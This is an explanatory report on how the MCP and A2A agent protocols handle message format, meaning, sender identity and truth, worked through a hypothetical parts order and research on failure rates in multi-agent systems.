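# Do Communication Standards for AI Agents Prevent Misunderstanding and Impersonation?

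## What are agent protocols, and what can go wrong between agents without them?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts with limited supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), a study of the sector by France's competition regulator, cites the European Commission's definition of an agent as software that perceives and interacts with a virtual environment and operates without direct human control. The regulator distinguishes agents from chat assistants by their ability to set goals, plan actions, coordinate other agents and operate external systems. It adds that assistants cannot take on these tasks without protocols.

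A protocol is a set of published rules for the form, order and handling of messages between systems. The two most discussed protocols for AI agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An agent uses MCP to find and call tools and data sources, such as a company's stock database. It uses A2A to find another agent and hand it a task. The agent that hands over the task is called the client agent, and the agent that receives it is called the remote agent. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads the kitchen inventory through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for a price and a delivery date. A supplier's agent may take several turns on the task and propose a substitute, and the restaurant's agent never sees how it reached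 its answer.

### Why agents from different developers need common rules

A protocol can save developers work by reducing the number of integrations they have to build. If N agent applications each need to reach M outside services without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pair, up to N × M in all. With a standard, each application and each service implements the same rules once, for a total of N + M implementations. Five applications and twenty services need up to 100 connectors without a standard and 25 implementations with one. Adding a sixth application takes twenty more connectors without a standard and one more implementation with one. The standard reduces the total only when (N − 1)(M − 1) is greater than 1, so very small groups, such as two applications and two services, gain nothing.

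Connecting agents to other agents poses a similar problem. Ten agents from ten developers form 45 pairs, and each pair could need its own link. With a shared protocol, they would need only ten implementations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says A2A was needed because engineers in supply chains and finance were writing integration code for one pairing at a time and starting again with every new vendor. As an example of MCP, the Autorité de la concurrence cites the server that the French government built for its open-data portal. Any compatible agent can use the server to search for a dataset or fetch its description.

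These totals are upper limits, since few firms need every possible link. They also depend on everyone adopting one standard, which has not happened. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least half a dozen other agent protocols, including Agentic Resource Discovery, launched in the summer of 2026, and quotes a Forrester analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". Many of these protocols do different jobs from MCP and A2A, so they are not all rivals. But if there were four true rivals and every party had to support all of them, the five applications and twenty services would again need 100 implementations.

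Someone who writes a connector by hand normally reads the other side's documentation or talks to its engineers, and may learn in the process that a field named "quantity" counts cartons. A shared protocol lets two agents connect even if their developers have never been in contact. This makes connecting them less work, but it also removes one chance for a person to notice a difference in meaning.

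### An order for 500 units

The following example is hypothetical, and later sections return to it. A manufacturer in Tokyo has an agent that buys parts. This agent asks a São Paulo supplier's agent for 500 units of one type of bracket "by Friday". Each bracket costs 8 dollars, and the manufacturer has authorised its agent to spend up to 5,000 dollars per order.

The buyer means 500 single brackets, at a total of 4,000 dollars. The supplier sells brackets in cartons of twelve, and its agent takes the request to mean 500 cartons, which is 6,000 brackets for 48,000 dollars. The deadline is also ambiguous. The buyer is in Tokyo, twelve hours ahead of the supplier in São Paulo, so a delivery that the supplier's agent books for Friday evening falls on Saturday morning for the buyer. The request also doesn't specify whether the goods must leave or arrive by Friday.

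The supplier's agent also cannot see that the buyer's agent is authorized to spend only 5,000 dollars. If the buyer's agent accepts the quote for 48,000 dollars, the supplier may ship goods that the manufacturer never agreed to pay for. The agent that answers the request may also belong to a fraudster, who could copy the supplier's name and description, quote an attractive price and collect a deposit.

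Many consumers, at least, cannot yet have an agent place an order of this kind. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence found no agent on the French market that could complete a purchase without the user, who still had to confirm and pay on the merchant's own site. It noted that US companies, including American Express, were beginning to build tools for fully automated purchases.

### Five ways an exchange can fail

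The example has room for every main way in which a message between agents can go wrong.

| Failure | In the constructed order | What a protocol could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
| The message does not arrive | The buyer's agent uses an address that the supplier has abandoned | Require acknowledgements and error codes, and give each task a number that the sender can query |
| The message cannot be parsed | The supplier's software expects other fields or another version of the protocol | Fix the format, declare the version, reject whatever does not fit |
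| The message is parsed but misread | 500 brackets become 500 cartons | Define fields and units narrowly; free text remains open to interpretation |
| The message comes from someone other than its apparent sender | A fraudster answers in the supplier's name | Require credentials or signatures that the receiver can check |
| The message is understood but untrue | The real supplier's agent reports 500 brackets in stock when the warehouse is empty | Record who made the claim and carry statements from third parties; the claim itself stays unchecked |

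Apart from delivery problems, the failures involve four things that a standard might secure: the format of a message, its meaning, the identity of its sender and the truth of what the sender says.

Protocols work best for delivery and format, because software can check both mechanically. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) explains that a client agent states which version of the protocol it uses, and a server that does not support that version returns a specific error. A longer job becomes a task with its own identifier and a defined state, such as working, completed or failed, which the client agent can check. The client agent can therefore discover that something has gone wrong, although no protocol can keep the supplier's server running.

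Misreading is harder to catch because every message can look correct. A schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must contain and their types, accepts the number 500 whether it counts brackets or cartons. AdExchanger's *The Fastest Path To Agentic AI In Advertising Isn’t Reinvention*, an opinion piece from the advertising trade, warns that an agent could confuse a budget with a target for how many times an advertisement is shown, unless the industry has agreed on a definition for every term in a request. The writer favours the trade's existing standards and concedes a possible bias, and the passage doesn't measure how often such errors happen. The error is still plausible, because a number alone doesn't show what it measures.

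Two programs can also implement the same standard differently. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, argues that a specification without conformance tests leaves too much room for interpretation, so programs end up with slightly different assumptions. Under the rules Jones describes, a proposed change on MCP's standards track needs a matching test before it can become final. Such tests can show that two programs handle the protocol the same way, but not that both agents take "unit" to mean one bracket.

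The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model", which covers the protocol's own vocabulary. Two agents that follow it agree on what a task is and when it counts as complete, but they can still disagree about what the task requires. The agent languages of the 1990s had already tried to close this gap. Jones and Blount acknowledge that a generic task model cannot contain every rule for commerce or finance. A2A therefore allows extensions, which are additional sets of rules that an agent lists in its Agent Card, the file that describes it. If an agent marks an extension as required, both sides must understand it before the exchange goes ahead. The members of a trade could use an extension to define "unit", provided they first agreed on a meaning.

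A digital signature can show that the holder of a certain key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but to prove identity, someone still has to establish that the key belongs to the supplier in São Paulo. Descriptions of A2A's signed Agent Cards differ on this point. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", while Jones and Blount claim only that a client can verify that the published details have not changed. The narrower claim is safer, because a fraudster can also sign a card.

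Protocols are least able to ensure that agents tell the truth. No message format can show whether the brackets are on the shelf. A protocol can identify who sent a false statement, so the buyer knows whom to hold responsible. It can also carry an attestation, a signed statement by a third party that a claim about an agent is true, but the buyer then depends on the third party's honesty and care.

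Authority to buy does not fit neatly under either identity or truth. In the constructed order, the buyer's agent does belong to the manufacturer, so an identity check succeeds, but its implied claim that it may spend 48,000 dollars is false. A2A's designers largely leave this to other standards. In the restaurant case of Jones and Blount, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies verifiable proof that someone authorised the purchase, which two agents using A2A alone would lack.

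### Where the standards came from and who governs them

MCP is the older of the two standards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and its competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later added support, according to Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores*. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

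Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) launched it as one of its own projects on 23 June. IBM had developed a competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A's first stable specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026. Two unrelated protocols are also abbreviated ACP, the Agent Client Protocol for coding tools and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

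On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation announced on its site that A2A was joining it as a hosted project. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move the same day, and the foundation's site now has a project page for A2A. The foundation also hosts MCP, but the two protocols remain separate specifications.

The foundation argues that governance should be shared so that no company has to build on a protocol whose future depends on one vendor's product decisions. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, the French competition regulator similarly recommended that the industry develop its standards openly, so that no dominant firm gains excessive control over them. Control matters most where a standard determines how agents find services because, as Branscombe observes, whoever shapes discovery also influences which services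 agents can find easily, or at all. Neutral governance may prevent such control, but it does not directly affect whether the supplier's agent reads "500 units" correctly.

### Support and actual use

Backers of A2A usually cite the number of organisations that support it, which the Linux Foundation put at more than 150 in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. Support can mean anything from a name on a partner list to a system that handles real orders. Other common figures don't measure use either. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members in August 2026, but a member need not use A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 262 contributing organisations, a count of those that work on the project's development.

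The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside other developers' apps. Tencent's messaging service, WeChat, is among the first large apps to connect this way, so users can start a message or call through Celia. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms, although this does not show how many customers do so.

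Only one count suggests that few firms use A2A, and it is hard to interpret. A picture caption in Rijo's explainer of November 2026 states that "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption does not name the firms or define use, and since the outlet covers advertising technology, they may be firms in that trade rather than AI developers at large. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate A2A's share of any market, but it does fit a pattern in which deployment lags behind announcements. PPC Land reports a more extreme case for UCP, the commerce protocol that Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Visa and others. Four months after the launch, Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found UCP on 26 of them.

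The evidence of use is stronger for MCP. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active servers at the end of 2025 and nearly 100 million monthly downloads of the associated development kits, and the Autorité de la concurrence repeats these figures. Both numbers come from the protocol's creator, and the download figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. But Business Standard notes that OpenAI also requires developers to use an MCP server if they want to connect an app to ChatGPT, one of the largest AI products, through its Apps SDK. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement and project page for A2A contain no comparable count of running servers or completed tasks.

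## How do agents exchange tasks and tool calls under A2A and MCP?

The manufacturer's agent in Tokyo could use A2A to send the bracket order to the supplier's agent in São Paulo, which could use MCP to reserve stock in the supplier's warehouse system. The messages below are simplified, but they follow A2A 1.0 and the MCP revision of 28 July 2026.

### Placing the order through A2A

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, divides an exchange into discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. Interruption is optional and can happen any number of times.

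In discovery, the buyer's agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card from a standard location on the supplier's web server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, description, version number, skills, supported optional features, and the formats it accepts and returns. The card must also list the agent's interfaces, each with a web address, the A2A version used there, and one of several technical forms for the messages, all of which carry the same content. The supplier fills in all the fields itself, including the optional ones for its company name, ways to authenticate and a signature.

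The buyer's agent then authenticates by a method that the card lists, such as an API key (a secret code issued to a customer). It sends its credentials in the web request that carries the A2A message, not in the message itself. After authenticating, the agent may be able to fetch a longer version of the card, which the supplier could use to show trade customers a skill that the public card leaves out.

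A skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may include sample requests. The supplier's card might list the skills "quote for parts" and "track a delivery". The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and no field in an A2A message names one. The buyer's agent reads the descriptions to decide whether this supplier can help, then writes its request. The supplier's agent has to work out from that request which skill the buyer wants, unless the two sides have agreed on an extension that states it.

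The request could look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please quote for 500 units, delivered by Friday." },
      { "data": { "item": "B-12", "quantity": 500 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The sender chooses the `messageId`, which distinguishes this message from others. The `role` field shows which way the message is going. `ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client agent to the remote agent, even if no human wrote it, but it doesn't prove who sent the message. The content goes in `parts`, each of which holds text, the contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.

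A2A does not define the names "item" and "quantity" in the structured part. The buyer's developers chose them, and the protocol would accept any other structured data in their place. Neither the structured part nor the sentence above it specifies whether 500 means brackets or cartons.

### From task to artifact

The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a message. For longer work, it creates a task and returns an identifier, which the buyer's agent includes in any later message about that task. A separate context identifier can group related tasks, such as a quote and the order that follows it.

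Each task has a state. The table omits the prefix `TASK_STATE_` from every value. It also omits the value `UNSPECIFIED`, which is for a task whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | In the bracket order |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The supplier's agent has received the request |
| `WORKING` | The remote agent is processing it | It is checking stock and calculating a price |
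| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | It needs more information | It asks whether "units" means single brackets |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | It needs authentication before it can go on | It wants proof of a trade account before it quotes a trade price |
| `COMPLETED` | The task ended successfully | It has returned a quote |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | The warehouse system broke down |
| `CANCELED` | The task stopped before completion | The buyer withdrew the request |
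| `REJECTED` | The remote agent declined the task | The supplier does not ship to Japan |

`INPUT_REQUIRED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED` pause a task. The buyer's agent answers a question by sending another message with the same task identifier, and the work resumes. The supplier's agent can use this to ask about cartons, but will only do so if it notices the ambiguity.

By default, the buyer's first request stays open until the task ends or pauses. The buyer's agent can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task by checking its state from time to time, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the supplier's agent an address to notify.

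The supplier's agent returns the quote as an artifact, which needs only an identifier and at least one part. Both "500 units, 48,000 dollars" and an itemised quote for 500 cartons of twelve brackets at 96 dollars each would be valid. The itemised quote gives the buyer's agent a much better chance of spotting the mistake, but A2A does not require it.

The specification advises agents to put results in artifacts rather than messages, and warns that messages are unreliable for delivering critical information. A client that loses its connection may miss some messages. If the supplier's agent mentioned only in a progress message that its prices were per carton, the buyer's agent might never receive that information.

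A task that has completed, failed, been canceled or been rejected accepts no further messages. If the buyer's agent notices the carton mistake after the quote arrives, it has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one. The buyer's agent can request cancellation while the task is still running, but the supplier's agent may be unable to stop in time.

Resending a request can also duplicate work. Suppose the buyer's agent orders 500 brackets, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent sends the order again. The supplier's agent may use the message identifier to recognise the duplicate, but the specification does not require it to, so the manufacturer could end up with two orders. A2A 1.0 added an operation that lists a client's existing tasks. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, notes that previously, a client that lost its task identifiers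 also lost track of the work. The buyer's agent can now check for an existing order before resending.

### Why the agents cannot see inside each other

The buyer's agent sees only the card, the messages, the task's state and the artifacts. The supplier's agent does not have to reveal its plans, memory or tools. The specification calls this "opaque execution" and lists it among the protocol's guiding principles.

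Lotfi and colleagues say the design lets agents from different vendors work together and protects intellectual property. The first reason is partly technical, because two agents may run on different software and store their plans in incompatible ways. A protocol that exposed those plans would also need a common format for them. The second reason extends to commercial secrets, since a supplier would be unlikely to use a protocol that showed customers its costs or the lowest price it would accept.

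The client agent cannot check how the remote agent carries out a task or what it does with the data and credentials it receives. If the supplier's agent converts 500 units into 6,000 brackets, the buyer's agent can learn of this only from what the supplier's agent sends back. The buyer's agent also can't see whether the supplier's agent has passed the job to a third agent.

Companies already trade with suppliers whose internal workings they cannot see, using itemised quotes and written contracts, so opacity doesn't make misunderstanding inevitable. But the artifact has to contain whatever the buyer needs to check, because the buyer's agent cannot look anywhere else.

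Lotfi and colleagues contrast A2A with MCP, whose servers they describe as subordinate tools under the full control of the program that uses them. This is true of a server that a company runs for itself, such as the supplier's warehouse system, but less true of one that another organisation runs, such as the French government's open-data server. MCP's rules allow for this case by requiring clients to treat a server's notes about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the client trusts the server.

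### Reserving stock through MCP

The supplier's agent now needs to reserve the brackets. In MCP the client is the part of an agent's software that connects to servers, and the warehouse system is the server. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a description of each tool it offers. One of them might be:

```json
{
  "name": "reserve_stock",
  "description": "Reserve stock for a customer order",
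  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item_code": { "type": "string" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["item_code", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

The language model reads the name and description to decide whether the tool suits its purpose. The `inputSchema` sets out what a call must contain, in a widely used notation called JSON Schema. A call to this tool must include an item code, as text, and a quantity, as a whole number of at least 1.

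The model picks the tool and supplies the values, and the client sends the call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "reserve_stock",
    "arguments": { "item_code": "B-12", "quantity": 500 }
  }
}
```

An MCP call specifies which tool to run, so the server does not have to guess what is being requested, unlike the supplier's agent that received the A2A message. The model still has to choose the right tool, using a description that the server's developers wrote.

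Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, makes the server responsible for checking tool inputs. The client has the same schema, so it can check a call before sending it and avoid a wasted request. The specification also recommends that clients show the inputs to the user, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and let a person refuse any call. A client that skips these recommendations still complies with the protocol.

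A tool can also have an output schema. The server must then return data that fits the schema, and the client should check the data against it. For example, the server might report that it has reserved 500 units of B-12, and the supplier's agent can use that information in its quote.

MCP servers report errors in two ways. If the client calls a tool that does not exist or sends a badly formed request, the server returns a protocol error, which a language model probably cannot fix. If the request is well formed but a value is unacceptable, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. In the specification's example, the departure date is in the past, and the error message gives the current date. The client should pass such explanations to the model so it can correct the call and try again.

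### What a schema catches and what it misses

The warehouse in the example counts stock in cartons, but the tool's description omits this. The schema would treat the following calls to `reserve_stock` differently.

| Call | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An item code but no quantity | Fails, because a required field is missing |
| Quantity "five hundred" | Fails, because the value is text and not a number |
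| Quantity -500 | Fails, because the value is below the minimum |
| Quantity 500, meaning single brackets | Passes, and the warehouse reserves 500 cartons |
| Quantity 5,000, where the agent meant 500 | Passes |
| Quantity 500, with an extra field `"unit": "piece"` | Passes, although the server may ignore the extra field |

JSON Schema permits fields the schema does not mention unless the developer forbids them. An agent could therefore state its unit in an extra field and pass the check, and the warehouse could reserve cartons instead. If the developer had forbidden extra fields, the call would have failed and revealed the disagreement about units.

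The official MCP specification describes a weather tool whose output includes a temperature. The schema requires only that the temperature be a number, and the unit, Celsius, appears in the accompanying description. Another example on the same page returns the weather in New York as text, with a temperature of 72°F. If a server put that 72 in the Celsius field, the result would pass validation, and a client would interpret a mild temperature as 72°C, which would be lethal.

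Developers can make schemas stricter by naming the field `quantity_in_pieces` or by requiring a `unit` field that accepts only "piece" or "carton". The November 2025 revision of MCP made the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema the default, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision lets schemas use any keyword in that version. A schema can now require, for example, that any order in cartons also include the number of pieces per carton.

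With such a rule, the warehouse could reject an order that leaves out the carton size, but it still could not tell that the agent had written "carton" when its principal wanted single brackets.

### The MCP revision of July 2026

Until this revision, a client opened a session before using any tools. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the client sent an opening request with its protocol version and capabilities, and the server replied with a session identifier. The client had to repeat this identifier in every later request, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and spread requests among them.

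The final text removes the opening exchange and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Every server must also offer an operation called `server/discover`, which clients can choose to call to learn which versions and features the server supports.

Without sessions, a server can no longer use the connection to keep track of what a client was doing. If a job takes several calls, a tool can create an identifier that the model passes back each time. For example, one warehouse tool could open a reservation and return the identifier `r-58`, and another could take that identifier and add items to the reservation. The protocol treats `r-58` as ordinary text.

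According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a visible identifier works better than hidden session data because the model can see it and carry it from one tool to another, but the announcement gives no measurements. The model must also copy the right identifier. If the supplier's agent is handling two orders and confuses `r-58` with `r-85`, checking against the schema won't catch the mistake, because both values fit. The server should check that the caller is authorized to use a reservation, but here the same agent is authorized to use both.

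An MCP server that needs more information during a call now returns its questions in a result marked `input_required`. The client then sends the original call again with the answers attached. The warehouse could use this to ask whether 500 means pieces or cartons. `INPUT_REQUIRED` in A2A serves a similar purpose, but an A2A client answers by adding a message to the open task instead of repeating the call.

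If a connection breaks while the client is waiting for a result, the client has to send the call again as a new request. The warehouse may already have reserved the brackets by then, and it could reserve them twice unless the tool's developers have guarded against duplicates. A supplier could likewise book a repeated A2A order twice.

### When old and new versions meet

A new protocol version can itself cause misreadings. The clearest case is A2A 1.0, released in March 2026. *A2A v1.0 Is Here* (Dumbris, 2026), posted on 15 March, puts the release three days earlier, which suggests 12 March. The software development kits (SDKs), which most programmers use instead of writing A2A messages by hand, came later. The Python kit was still in pre-release on 10 April, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that the JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on 22 July.

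Version 1.0 changed several things that a program needs in order to read a message.

| Item | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a message | `{"kind": "text", "text": "500 brackets"}` | `{"text": "500 brackets"}` |
| State of a running task | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Role of the client | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Agent's address on its card | `url` | Inside `supportedInterfaces` |
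| Operation that sends a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |

In the old version of A2A, programs checked an object's `kind` field to identify its type. In the new version, they check which other field is present, so an object with a `text` field is text. The change came with a move to Protocol Buffers, a format for defining data that identifies types this way. One Protocol Buffers file is now the authoritative definition of every message, which the specification's developers expect will keep different implementations consistent. In the summary of their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two A2A maintainers called the breaking changes unavoidable.

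*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a test that shows where old and new programs fail to connect. The test used the Python SDK to pair 0.3 and 1.0 clients with three servers: a 0.3 server, a 1.0 server with compatibility mode off, and a 1.0 server with compatibility mode on.

| Client | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, compatibility off | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
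| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

The old client stopped with an error before sending any message because it could not find the field `url` in the Agent Card. Compatibility mode is off by default, so a supplier that upgrades its server without changing this setting locks out every customer whose agent still uses 0.3. Upgrading the client first is safer, at least with this SDK, because the new client translates its messages for an old server. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* page, for example, documents a service that still returns 0.3 cards.

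The test's agent answered every request with the same greeting, sent as a direct message, so the server never created a task. The test therefore did not cover the exchange of any renamed task states.

Those states could cause a failure in which neither side sees an error message. Suppose the manufacturer's developers upgrade the SDK but overlook a line in their own program that waits for the state `completed`. The supplier's agent finishes the order and reports `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The program finds no match, so it keeps waiting or eventually treats the order as failed and places it again. No source here measures how often this happens, but the Agentic AI Foundation warns that the change affects every hand-written parser and expects old and new message formats to coexist during the migration.

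A2A's main protection is the version number that a client sends with each request. This would not have helped the old client in the forum test, because it failed while reading the card, before it could send a request.

An agent must treat a request without a version number as version 0.3, because older clients may not send one. If a new client leaves the number out by mistake, the agent has to read a 1.0 message by the 0.3 rules. The specification also warns developers against letting a client that needs recent features fall back to an older version automatically. For example, a buyer's agent that fell back to 0.3 could lose the operation that lists its tasks, which it needs to check for a duplicate order.

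Stored copies of Agent Cards can also go out of date. According to the forum post, Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company agents, keeps its own copy of a card when a customer registers an agent. If the supplier later changes its card to support both versions, someone has to update that copy.

MCP handles versions in a similar way. Each request states its version, and a server that does not support that version returns an error. For web connections, the version appears in both the request's header and its body, and the two must match. According to the documentation of MCP's Python SDK, if the version is missing, the server also guesses, assuming the revision of 26 March 2025.

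The July revision of MCP requires every result to state whether it is complete or needs more input. Older servers never included this field, so new clients must treat a result without it as complete. MCP's maintainers have also adopted a policy of keeping a feature for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal.

The MCP and A2A projects both test whether software follows their rules. MCP ranks its SDKs in tiers, and its project blog reports that the Ruby SDK passed all the conformance tests when it reached version 1.0. A2A has SDKs in six languages and an integration testing kit. The SDKs do not all adopt a new version at the same time. The JavaScript SDK came four months after the A2A 1.0 specification, for example, so companies that use different languages may have to run mixed versions for a while. SDK tests also do not cover the code that a company writes around the SDK. The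 manufacturer's program could use a fully conformant SDK and still wait for a state called `completed`.

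## How often do agents misunderstand each other, and does the protocol change that?

Researchers have been counting failures in teams of AI agents since at least 2025, but in most of these teams a single developer chose the models and wrote every agent's instructions. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often agents built by different developers, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent, would misunderstand each other. They are more useful for showing which misunderstandings occur and whether a protocol could have prevented them.

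### Failures inside agent teams

Much of this work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also built a language-model judge to label traces at scale. Their full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that the judge was 94% accurate against human experts and that the frameworks had failure rates between 41% and 87%.

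One of MAST's three categories covers six types of failure between agents: restarting a conversation and losing its context, failing to ask for clarification, drifting away from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against their own reasoning. A supplier's agent that booked 500 cartons without asking what "units" meant would have failed to ask for clarification.

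*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks failures down by type, and those between agents make up 32.3% of the total. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8%, conversation resets for 2.2% and ignored input for 1.9%. The other three types, including withheld information, account for the remaining 21.4%. The paper presents these as figures for its own agents, but at least two are identical to MAST's, so it probably repeats the 2025 results rather than replicating them.

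These percentages are shares of failures, not of all exchanges, so the 6.8% doesn't measure how often agents fail to ask a necessary question. The 32.3% includes some failures that are not misunderstandings, since an agent that acts against its own reasoning may have understood the other agents. It may also leave out some misunderstandings, because MAST counts disobeying the task specification (11.8%) as a system design problem, and some of those agents may have misread the specification.

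Newer models may fail less often or in different ways, so the 2025 figures are best treated as a historical baseline. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on MAST's failures, notes that clear roles and written procedures reduce design errors, but that misalignment between agents persists. Agents often receive each other's messages but fail to combine the information in them.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a new taxonomy of failures, based on debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Agents failed to recover from a mistake or accept a correction in 94.9% of those runs, and the group made a faulty decision, such as agreeing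 too early, in 83.4%.

For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Failed and successful debates differed most in how long a wrong interpretation lasted. A persistent wrong framing appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents corrected a misread question fairly easily if they caught it early, but once the group had agreed on a wrong interpretation, they tended to keep it in later rounds.

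Agents from different developers may run on different models. Pitre and colleagues found that teams that mixed models had more communication failures than teams that used one model, but fewer failures to recover. They suggest that copies of the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. Their main text gives no figures for this comparison. Their agents were also debating a common question, so the finding may not apply to a buyer and a supplier, who each start with information that the other lacks.

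### Why one message format loses information that another keeps

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies agents that hold different pieces of evidence. In its opening example, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the seller delivered. There are two types, equally likely and chosen independently for the order and the delivery. If the agents tell each other the types, they know at once whether the seller delivered the right one. If each sends only its estimate of the probability of a match, both send 50%, whichever type they saw. Both estimates are correct, but exchanging them gives neither agent any new information about whether the connectors match.

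Chu and Shen separate three requirements for successful communication. Sufficiency means the kind of message can carry the information needed for the decision. Selection means the sender picks out the relevant evidence and sends it. Utilization means the receiver uses the evidence correctly. An exchange can fail on any of these even if every message is valid.

Sufficiency can be measured. Chu and Shen score each prediction by its logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of 0, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. They then define the information lost by reporting probabilities as

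Δ_P = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U)

R\*(U) is the lowest expected loss for a reader who sees all the agents' evidence, and R\*(P\*) is the lowest for a reader who sees only the probability each agent correctly derives from its own evidence. In the connector example, the agents' combined evidence determines the answer, so R\*(U) is 0. Both agents report 50%, which leaves the reader at 50%, so R\*(P\*) is log 2. Neither agent made a mistake, so the whole loss comes from sending probabilities instead of evidence.

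Agents sometimes need to share only their probabilities. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time, and the machine was equally likely to be faulty or sound beforehand. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% probability, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three odds gives 343 to 27, or about 93%, the same probability a reader would calculate from the raw readings. (If the agents had also seen some of the same evidence, the reader would have to correct for counting it three times.) This works because the sensors err independently and each reading is evidence about the fault by itself. A connector type is evidence about a match only when compared with the other type.

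To test this with language models, Chu and Shen used orders and products that each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating. When agents exchanged probabilities and a formula combined them, the answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed the underlying facts to a model, the model answered all 60 correctly. The result was the same for all three models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters) and a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

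If each rating has two levels and the higher one satisfies every order, only 18 of the 64 possible pairs are compatible. A program that always answered "incompatible" would then be right 72% of the time. Even the agents that exchanged probabilities did only about as well, with 44 of 60 correct (73%).

In a further test with nine settings, Chu and Shen compared the theoretical and observed losses. The two differed by at most 0.020 for the larger Qwen model. The gap was larger for the smaller model because it miscalculated probabilities and misused evidence.

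An itemised quote would reveal the carton mistake in the bracket order, but the buyer's agent could not find it if the supplier's agent sent only the note "95% confident that this meets your request".

### When it helps to ask first

Chu and Shen used a repair manual to test selection. One agent knew an error code, and another had a table that gave a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. The messages could contain at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

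If the agent with the table doesn't know the code, it can only send as many rows as fit in its message. A fixed rule sent seven rows, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The model reading them had to guess in the other 71, and it answered 74 of the 100 correctly overall. When the agent with the code sent it first, the other agent could reply with just the right row, and both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly.

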